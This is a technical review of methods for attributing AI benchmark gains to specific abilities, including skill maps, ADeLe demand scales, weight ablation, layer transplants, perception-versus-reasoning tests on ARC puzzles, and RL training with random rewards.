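Each tree was built from half of a sample of 3,000 questions and checked on the other half. A model's weak groups ranked in a similar order in both halves, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. This is good evidence that the trees find real weaknesses, but it does not show that the gap between two versions would be equally large on new questions. A group's name can also mislead. If DROP's grader accepted only one way of writing large numbers, a change in how GPT-5.4 wrote them would look like a loss of calculation skill.

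### Reading a level from a success curve

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) keeps the categories fixed but replaces yes-or-no labels with graded levels. The ADeLe Team argue that factor analysis can miss an ability that nearly all models of a generation have, or that nearly all lack, because such an ability explains little of the variation between them. They cite this as one reason factor studies of language models have reached conflicting results, and they prefer to define abilities in advance.

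*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates test items on 18 scales. Eleven describe abilities such as logical reasoning, and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above, using written definitions and examples for each level. For instance, predicting where someone will look for a marble that was moved in their absence might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

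The ratings can show that a benchmark measures an ability other than the one it is meant to measure. On MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, the scale that best separates easy items from hard ones is attention, the ability to find relevant details in a text. A new model version that scores higher on this benchmark may only have become better at finding numbers in patients' notes.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group items by their level of demand and calculate the success rate at each level. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve:

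P(success at level l) = σ(k(A − l)).

Here k is the steepness of the curve and A is the model's ability, the difficulty level at which it should succeed half the time. In the preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimated Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's ability in natural science knowledge at 4.3. If k were 1, the model should answer 79% of level 3 items and 33% of level 5 items correctly.

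The ability estimate depends less on the mix of items than an average score does. The Llama model scored 62% on the items used for that curve. Copying the level 5 items 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models have taken the test, so an evaluator can compare two versions of a model without the large sample of other models that factor analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index need.

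But the rule for selecting items can make a gain in one ability appear as a gain in another. An item counts towards a level on one scale only if its demands on all the other scales are no higher. Suppose an item requires level 4 mathematics and level 3 natural science. A model that is excellent at mathematics but knows little science gets it wrong. The item counts as a failure on the mathematics curve and is left out of the science curve. If the next version knows the science and answers correctly, its estimated ability in mathematics goes up.

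### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a separate predictor using only an item's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictors by how often they gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The average was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks.

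These results show that the ratings capture much of what makes items difficult, even on unfamiliar tests. They are weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the predictors did not use those profiles. A predictor can do well by recognising items that are hard for almost every model. In one experiment, *SkillEval* scored 0.68 on the same kind of measure when it assigned every new model the same average profile, and only 0.69 when it estimated each profile from thousands of answers.

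ADeLe levels are also used to track progress. By 2026, 21 models had profiles, none of them Claude models. The best levels rose almost linearly with release date on almost every group of scales, and they have now passed 5 on all of them. The test has no items rated above 5, so estimates for the strongest models depend on how often they fail items below their estimated level. A new version could therefore get a higher level by making fewer careless mistakes, without becoming able to solve anything harder.

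### Stable profiles can still be wrong

*SkillEval* reports that when its diagnosis model was trained five times, the ability dimensions correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. The correlation for IRTNet, which has no skill map, was at most 0.43, even after rotation. A user who repeats the analysis with a skill map will therefore get nearly the same profile.

This stability does not show that the profile is correct. The map ties each dimension to the same items in every run, so a dimension will tend to come out the same even if its name is wrong. In the three-question example, the map with swapped headings would also give identical results every time.

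A human check of the labels is more direct evidence. Three engineering graduates judged whether the question required the skill in 780 question-skill pairs, covering all 100 skills. By majority vote they accepted 652 pairs (83.6%), so about one label in six was wrong. They did not check whether the map omitted any required skills. If an item requires both geometry and careful reading but the map lists only geometry, an improvement in reading will count as an improvement in geometry.

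The labels also depend on whether the labeller sees the solution. For 2,470 mathematics and science items, the researchers compared labels based on the question alone with labels based on the question and its solution. The two sets overlapped by 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical wording, compared with 0.73 for two runs that both used only the question. A second language model, asked which set was better, did not favour either overall. The same test may therefore have several plausible sets of labels, and a gain could be attributed to different skills depending on which set is used.

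The researchers also tested whether a model's estimated mastery of a skill predicted its accuracy on new items requiring that skill, beyond what its other results already predicted. The average correlation was 0.35 after they controlled for overall accuracy, but randomly reassigning the new items to skills still gave 0.22. The correlation fell to 0.135 when they controlled for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and to 0.021 when they controlled for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. The skill estimates therefore contained real information, but almost none beyond what the separate subtask scores already provided.

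Restricting each item to its listed skills also makes predictions for unseen items slightly less accurate. On items seen in training, *SkillEval* and IRTNet predicted success about equally well, with scores of about 0.82 on the ranking measure. On unseen items, *SkillEval* fell to 0.72 and IRTNet to 0.75. *SkillEval* was more useful for comparing models on a whole benchmark. Its predicted scores for the unseen mathematics items correlated at 0.98 with the actual scores, compared with 0.85 for IRTNet. But when the researchers excluded two benchmarks from training altogether, *SkillEval*'s predictions for items in those benchmarks were no better than chance.

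### Skills that occur together

Even a perfectly labelled map can't separate two skills if every item requires both. If the three-question test had contained only question 3, the new version's success would have shown that it had both skills, but not which one the old version had lacked. ADeLe has a milder form of this problem. Its ratings for conceptualisation and abstraction correlate at more than 0.8 with those on two other scales, so relatively few items help separate these abilities.

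Models that have one skill often have another, even when separate items test the two. *SkillEval* estimates that 52 of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 models that had mastered the divisibility rules had also mastered dice rolls. An evaluator can still measure the two skills separately in a new model if there are enough items for each. However, a wrong label is harder to notice, because a model that improves at one skill will often have improved at the other too.

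## Disabling weights to find what a benchmark depends on

A skill map records what someone thinks a question requires. Researchers who have a model's weights can check these judgements by ablation, which means disabling the weights that seem to support one ability and seeing which benchmark scores fall.

*Benchmark Profiling* applied this method to ten abilities based on a theory of human intelligence. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial, and temporal. The other three are recalling general knowledge, recalling details from a passage, and understanding semantic relationships, such as who manages whom in a company. A language model, o4-mini, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

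### The Ability Impact Score

The researchers ranked weights by their estimated effect on the model's loss, L, which measures its error on one ability's questions. The gradient, ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight w changes. Setting w to zero therefore changes the loss by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w, and the importance of a weight is the size of this change:

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|.

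A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has an importance of 0.01, because disabling it should raise the loss by 0.01. If the gradient were +0.02, disabling the weight should lower the loss by 0.01 instead, but the importance would be the same. The ranking therefore includes weights that hinder an ability as well as weights that support it.

For each ability, the researchers set the top 1.024% of weights in the model's MLP layers to zero. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information about each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. The researchers then tested the ten damaged models on ten benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score (AIS) for each combination:

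AIS = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing).

A score of 1 means that the damage removed everything the model had achieved beyond guessing, and a score of 0 means that it had no effect. Llama answered 77.1% of CommonsenseQA correctly. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The benchmark's highest AIS, for inductive reasoning, corresponds to a fall to about 73.5%:

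(77.1 − 73.5) / (77.1 − 20) = 0.063.

Without the correction for guessing, the same fall would give only 0.047.

A negative AIS means that accuracy rose after the ablation. The lowest score in the study was −0.0098, for knowledge recall on LogiQA. On a test with four options, that is a rise of at most 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. *Benchmark Profiling* suggests another explanation, that an irrelevant ability can mislead a model. The answers in LogiQA follow from the stated premises, so outside knowledge might make a wrong option look attractive.

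### What the benchmarks seemed to need

These are the results for six of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Highest scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Knowledge recall 0.091, semantic relationships 0.087 | Temporal 0.044 |
| CommonsenseQA | Inductive 0.064, spatial 0.056 | Commonsense and semantic relationships 0.026 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Quantitative 0.069, deductive 0.068 | Analogical 0.011 |
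| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Spatial 0.094, temporal 0.094 | Inductive 0.019 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Semantic relationships 0.328, commonsense 0.273 | Deductive 0.047 |
| MBPP (programming) | Inductive 0.132, three others 0.122 | Deductive and contextual recall 0.092 |

CommonsenseQA depended least on commonsense reasoning. GSM8K depended most on knowledge recall and semantic relationships, and quantitative reasoning ranked sixth, at 0.060.

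The published scores also don't match the published accuracies. Disabling the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%. Nobody can guess the answers to GSM8K, so the formula gives 0.040, but the published score is 0.060. On NQ-Open, disabling the weights for contextual recall lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%, which gives 0.33, but the published score is 0.09. The order of abilities within a benchmark may still be right, because both GSM8K scores that readers can recalculate are too high by the same factor of about 1.5. Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable. *Benchmark Profiling* concludes that programming tests depend most heavily on the ten abilities, but a score of 0.33 would put NQ-Open level with the highest score for HumanEval, a programming test.

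Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for a link between mathematics and recall. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered least on average across a large body of text. The edited model almost stopped reciting memorised passages. It kept 74% to 86% of its original accuracy on factual questions answered from memory and 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy tests, but 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. On one GSM8K problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may therefore rely on memorised sums, or on narrowly used weights similar to those that store facts. In either case, a fall in a GSM8K score need not mean that the model reasons less well.

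### Checks on the questions, the layers and other models

Ten postgraduate students and early-career researchers volunteered to read 50 of the diagnostic questions each and choose which of the ten abilities each question tested. They picked the intended label 92.2% of the time, and their accuracy for individual abilities ranged from 74% to 100%. People can therefore recognise what the questions are meant to test, but this does not show that Llama uses that ability to answer them.

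When the researchers disabled the top weights for quantitative reasoning in all layers, GSM8K accuracy fell to 9.0% and the model's answers became repeated numbers. Disabling weights only in MLP layers kept its writing fluent, but this hides any ability that depends on attention. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) disabled five of the same Llama model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up attention layers. Its GSM8K score fell by 40.6 points, whereas disabling the MLP weights for quantitative reasoning had lowered it by 3.1. Disabling the five heads lowered the model's average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point.

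*Benchmark Profiling* also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers rescaled each benchmark's ten scores to a 0–1 range and compared the models' profiles using a similarity measure that equals 1 when they are identical. Similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. The researchers interpreted this as broad agreement because every value exceeded 0.5, but two unrelated profiles of evenly spread random numbers would typically score around 0.8 under the published formula. The comparison is therefore little evidence that the profiles hold across models.

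The study reports no test in which the researchers disabled the same number of random weights. Such a test matters because disabling random parts of a model can lower one score and barely affect another. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) disabled 126 random neurons, each a single channel in a layer, in Qwen3-8B. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, but its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. An analyst who didn't know the neurons were random might have concluded that they were used for mathematics.

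### How selective the damage is

Weights that matter for one ability often matter for others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues found 90 neurons, 0.0072% of the total, that were highly active on every kind of task they tried. Disabling them reduced the scores for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems to zero. Bair and colleagues found single attention heads with similarly broad effects. Disabling one of them lowered the model's scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general benchmarks, so someone who tested only mathematics would have mistaken it for a head specific to mathematics.

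The format of a test can cause the same mistake. In two smaller Llama models, disabling one attention head reduced scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, almost to the level of guessing. MMLU scores also collapsed, so the drop on WMDP doesn't show that the head holds hazardous knowledge. Other language abilities survived, and Bair and colleagues suggest that such heads handle multiple-choice questions about knowledge in general. All the diagnostic questions in *Benchmark Profiling* are multiple-choice, so its ten sets of weights may share a component of this kind.

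One remedy is to spare the weights that other abilities also use. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ranked weights by their size and activity on mathematics problems. Disabling the top-ranked weights destroyed the model's mathematical ability and its other abilities too. They then removed from the list any weights that also ranked highly on reading or general knowledge questions. In a small Llama model, this cut the list from 15% of all weights to less than 2%. Disabling the remaining weights still removed nearly all mathematical ability, but it harmed other tasks only about as much as disabling random weights did.

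The best evidence that ablation can be selective comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in six models of 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and looked for the neurons that accounted for the difference. Because both problems have the same format, neurons that merely handle the format should mostly cancel out. They then replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons with its values from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on every other task:

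| Source of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on tasks in the same domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average | 25.9% | 2.5% |

These domains are broad. The results support distinguishing mathematics from grammar, but the table puts mathematics, logic and programming in one domain, so it can't be used to tell those three apart. Some abilities may also be hard to isolate. *SCALPEL* (2026) tried to remove 24 abilities from a small Llama model and succeeded with almost all of them, but removing dialogue or general text generation risked damaging other abilities too.

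### Needing a weight and gaining from it

Even a perfectly selective ablation shows only what one version of a model depends on. Suppose an update raises a model's mathematics score from 50% to 70% without changing how well the model reads. Disabling the weights the model uses for reading would reduce the score from 70% to zero, although those weights contributed nothing to the 20-point gain.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) disabled layers one by one in Qwen and Llama models before and after several kinds of further training. The layers that mattered most for mathematics stayed the same. Disabling layers only in the improved model would therefore have identified layers that were already critical before the improvement.

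Ranking weights by gradient may even direct attention away from the weights responsible for a change in score. *ReasonAny* (2026) took the weight changes produced by reasoning training and added parts of them to the original Qwen2.5-7B. Adding only the changes to the 10% of weights with the lowest gradients brought the GSM8K score to 83.2%, while adding the changes to the weights with the highest gradients made performance collapse.

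A better design starts with the old and new versions and swaps only the parts that differ between them. The researcher copies a changed part into the old model to test whether it is enough to produce the gain, and restores that part to its old state in the new model to test whether the gain depends on it. The researcher also swaps parts of equal size from elsewhere, to check that the location matters, and measures other abilities after each swap.

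Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, made both exchanges with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained further on medicine. They chose layers 13 to 18 because the model's internal representations of medical questions had shifted most there. These are the results on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions:

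| Layers 13–18 | All other layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 63.2% |
| Medical | Original | 69.6% |
| Original | Medical | 73.8% |
| Medical | Medical | 73.0% |

Copying layers 13 to 18 from the medical model into the original raised the score by 6.4 points, about two-thirds of the 9.8-point difference between the versions. But restoring the original layers in the medical model did not lower its score, which suggests that layers 13 to 18 account for none of the gain. Both results can be true if medical training made overlapping improvements in several places. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns 2.8 points to layers 13 to 18 and 7.0 to the other layers, a very different answer from the one either exchange would give alone.

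### Transplanting gains in reasoning

Lee and colleagues also looked for the source of gains in mathematics. They used six sets of models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each set contained a base model and two descendants, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. In each reasoning model, they found the block of layers, 15% to 35% of the total, where representations had shifted most from the base. They then copied that block into the instruction-following model without further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on 87 problems from MATH500, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition. Copying blocks of the same size that did not overlap it lowered accuracy on average.

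The gain was fairly specific. In five of the sets, the reasoning model was 7.6 to 21.8 points better at factual recall, but the transplant changed recall by only −5.0 to +2.8 points. The transplant also lengthened the solutions, so it may have partly transferred a tendency to write more. When the researchers forced the original models to keep writing, some improved as much as they had with the transplant and others did not. The gains varied, and AIME 2024 scores fell slightly in two of the six models. The recipient was a sibling of the reasoning model, not its predecessor, so the experiment does not break down the gain from one release to the next.

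Copying individual neurons gave a sharper contrast. *NEX* (2026) sorted neurons in the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B by whether their activity was associated with productive reasoning. Copying the productive neurons into the "Instruct" version raised average accuracy by 7.8 points, while copying the unproductive ones lowered it by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gain was 2.0 points.

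Researchers can also remove a change from the new version. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) approximated what reasoning training had changed in the MLP layers and linked one part of that change to hesitation, which makes answers longer. Suppressing that part in the reasoning model shortened its answers and lowered accuracy only slightly. A noticeable change in behaviour can therefore accompany a gain in accuracy while contributing little to it.

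Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether reasoning training adds abilities or teaches a model to use those it has. They identified what the reasoning model was doing, such as checking a result, at points where it and the base model would have written different words. They then shifted the base model's internal activity towards the same step, without changing its weights. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, this recovered about 76% of the gain on three mathematics tests. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B as the reasoning model, for example, the base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. Shifts in random directions made the base model worse.

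For models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the same procedure recovered only 11% of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use existing ones. They acknowledge that their nudges may simply have been poorly suited to the imitation-trained models. The reasoning model also contributed to the 76% result, because it chose each step and influenced the strength of the nudges. Still, two models with similar gains on the same benchmark may have improved in different ways, and neither their scores nor an ablation of the final models would show the difference.

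## ARC puzzles and the separation of perception from reasoning

Disabling weights requires access to a model's internals. Evaluators without that access can alter the questions instead, or split a task into stages and help the model with one of them.

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) listed 12 skills that reading might require. For each skill, they altered the questions in ten reading tests to remove the features of the text that a reader would need to use it. BERT-large, a strong language model at the time, kept on average 78.5% of its original score when they shuffled the words within each sentence, 89.2% when they left only content words, and 95.4% when they put the sentences in random order. On one test they replaced every word with a numbered part of speech, so that "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became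 three numbered nouns. After training on text in this form, the model still scored 61.2 out of 100.

If a model still answers a question correctly after such a removal, the question doesn't require the skill. A wrong answer proves less, because another model might have managed without the skill. Questions the model couldn't answer before the removal provide no evidence either way. The same logic applies when comparing two versions of a model. If the newer version correctly answers a question that the older one missed, and still does so with the words shuffled, that success is no evidence of better grammar.

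### A small puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. In this small puzzle of the same kind, digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell and slashes separate the rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 200 / 200 / 220 | 002 / 002 / 022 |
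| Example 2 | 110 / 010 / 000 | 011 / 010 / 000 |
| Test | 300 / 330 / 000 | ? |

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the answer is 003 / 033 / 000. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns.

ARC scores depend on perception as well as reasoning, because a solver who misreads the grid will fail the puzzle however well they reason afterward. People usually treat the scores as a measure of abstract reasoning, since each puzzle has its own rule and requires almost no prior knowledge. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, writes on its *Leaderboard* that the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, measured "passive fluid intelligence". The Fluid Intelligence axis in the four-axis analysis of Epoch AI's data is based largely on the same puzzles.

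### Describing each image on its own

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate perception from reasoning by testing models in two ways. In the one-stage version, a model received all the images in a puzzle and answered directly. In the two-stage version, a model first described each image in words without seeing the others. A model then received the images and descriptions and answered.

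Describing each image separately prevents the first stage from passing on the answer, because the rule can be found only by comparing an input with its output. A model given only the first input above can describe a red L on the left, but nothing in that image shows that the L will be mirrored. If the model were given the input and output together, it might write that the shape had been flipped, leaving the second stage little to infer.

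The researchers used three tests. Mini-ARC has smaller, simpler ARC puzzles. In Bongard-LOGO, the model must find a concept that one set of drawings shares and another lacks. In ACRE, it must work out which objects activate a board. The same model handled both stages:

| Test | Model | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
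| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, also read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 tasks from each test and attributed every failure to the earliest step that went wrong. In the abstract, they attribute about 80% of failures to perception. In the one-stage versions, perception accounted for 103 of 120 failures.

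Counting only the earliest error makes perception look more important than it may be. Suppose a model misreads half of all puzzles and, independently, fails to find the rule in half. Out of 100 puzzles, 50 would count as perception failures and only 25 as reasoning failures, although the model is equally weak at both.

A fairer comparison is how often the model reasoned correctly once it had perceived the puzzle correctly. The published error counts for 50 Mini-ARC puzzles give these figures:

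| Version | Perceived correctly | Solved, of those perceived correctly | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 11 of 50 (22%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 12% |
| Two stages | 26 of 50 (52%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 26% |

The overall score more than doubled while success at reasoning stayed about the same, though 11 puzzles are too few for a precise estimate. Someone who saw only a rise from 12% to 26% between two versions of a model could easily conclude that its reasoning had improved. GPT-4o also failed half of the puzzles it perceived correctly, so perception was not its only weakness.

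Wang and colleagues then tested ACRE with GPT-4o writing the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 doing the reasoning, which raised the score from 34.5% to 82.5%. GPT-4o alone, in one stage, scored 93%, so most of the gap between the models seems to come from perception. It would be useful to test the reverse combination too, with GPT-4o reasoning from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, because swapping layers between two versions of a medical model gave different answers in the two directions. The researchers would have to hide the images from GPT-4o, or it could correct the descriptions itself.

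### Whether the descriptions do some of the reasoning

Descriptions might also help because writing them involves some of the reasoning. The prompts directed the describing model to features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Calling four red cells an L groups them into the unit that makes the rule easiest to state, and finding that unit is arguably part of abstract reasoning.

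This objection is strongest for Bongard-LOGO, where a description of a single drawing can name the shared concept if that concept is a particular shape. It is weakest for ACRE, because a list of the objects in one image doesn't reveal which of them activates the board. Better descriptions had their largest effect on ACRE.

The error counts are also some evidence that the descriptions did not supply much of the reasoning. If they had, models should have made fewer reasoning errors on the puzzles they perceived correctly. With descriptions, the rate of these errors rose from 45% to 50% on Mini-ARC and from 9% to 16% on Bongard-LOGO, and fell from 33% to 28% on ACRE. But the puzzles that models could perceive only with descriptions may have had harder rules, which would hide some of the help.

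The second stage also received more text than the one-stage version, and extra text alone can improve performance. A comparison with descriptions of similar length that listed every cell's colour without naming objects would help separate these explanations.

### The same rule on a larger grid

Many ARC evaluations present the grids as text. Perception then means recovering two-dimensional shapes from a line of digits, where two vertically adjacent cells may be dozens of tokens apart. The blogger anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, tested how much this matters by duplicating every row and column of a puzzle. Doing this to the small puzzle above would turn its 3 × 3 grids into 6 × 6 grids, with four times as many cells but the same mirror rule.

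OpenAI's o1-mini retried 57 puzzles that it had solved in an earlier test, and it solved 39 of them (68%) again at their original size. It then solved only 8 (21%) of the enlarged versions of those 39, a fall too large for luck to explain.

The test doesn't show whether o1-mini misread the larger grids or made mistakes while writing out answers four times as long. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, separated finding a rule from applying it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.5% when it found the rule from images and applied it to grids in text, and 42.5% when it used text for both. When it applied the rules found from images to grids shown as images, its score fell from 45.5% to 25.0%. The model and the rules were the same, so the 20.5-point drop came from handling the grid.

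Models' sensitivity to grid size could make a modest improvement look like a large one. According to anokas, models before OpenAI's o3 struggled when a puzzle's example grids contained more than 512 cells in total, while o3's limit was perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,024 cells, which is between the two limits. For people, difficulty did not depend on grid size.

Suppose two models both find the right rule in 90% of the puzzles they can read. The older model can read 20 puzzles out of 100 and the newer one can read 90, so the score rises from 18% to 81% with no improvement in reasoning. A similar improvement in reading may have contributed to o3's score of 366 out of 400, but o3 may also have reasoned better, and anokas had no access to o3 to run the enlarged-grid test on it.

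To find out whether perception or reasoning improved, an evaluator could give both versions of the model the same puzzles at several grid sizes. Better perception should help mainly on large grids, while better reasoning should also help on small ones, unless the older version already solves nearly all of those.

### Current scores and competing explanations

ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen sharply. The winning team in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

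These scores measure whole systems, so they can rise for reasons other than better perception or better reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents write and test programs that transform the grids. A program can produce a large output grid without copying errors, which removes one of the difficulties that larger grids create. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design, inference and training rather than to any single component.

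ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions. A model must explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the score for each completed level as

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where h is a human baseline for the number of actions and a is the number the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25%, so wasted exploration is costly whether its cause is poor perception or poor reasoning.

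Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and returns its actions to the game. The standard harness lets a model keep notes that it chooses to write. A provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report these results:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
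|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

ARC Prize's own failure analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models with much weaker results, both below 0.5%. The most common failure was noticing an action's effect without turning it into a general rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and sometimes completed a level without understanding why. By this account, the models perceived enough but reasoned poorly about what they saw.

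Memory may explain part of that weakness, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning can easily appear unable to build a general rule. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

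Banwait argues that perception is the main limit. On the opening level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without success when given the screen as a grid of numbers, but needed 12 to 24 when given an image. This was a single trial on one level. On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone and succeeded in six actions after receiving a written briefing. But the briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which is much of what the model was supposed to infer.

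A briefing generated automatically from the screen gives away less. In Banwait's full runs on the public games, the agent scored 59.4% without this briefing and 63.5% with it. This gain is much smaller than in the single-level trials, and the briefing may not account for all of it, because there was only one run of each kind and other settings may have differed.

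## Mathematics gains from training with random rewards

New software around a model can raise its score without changing the model. Training changes the model, but a higher score afterwards does not show that the model learned what its trainers meant to teach. An extreme example came from mathematics in 2025.

Developers teach many models to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program compares each final result with the known answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, compares each reward with the average for that question. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the text of the right answers more probable and that of the wrong ones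 less probable, without showing the model a correct solution written by someone else.

### Rewards for wrong answers and coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which began with 49.4% on MATH500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
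|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

To reward wrong answers, the researchers chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that answer again. They suggest that many such answers come from largely sound reasoning. Random rewards contain no information about which reasoning is sound, yet they worked almost as well. Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% still led to gains of 15 to 20 points, while never giving a reward had no effect.

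General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewarded for wrong answers or at random. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model.

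The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. That edition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

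### More frequent use of an old habit

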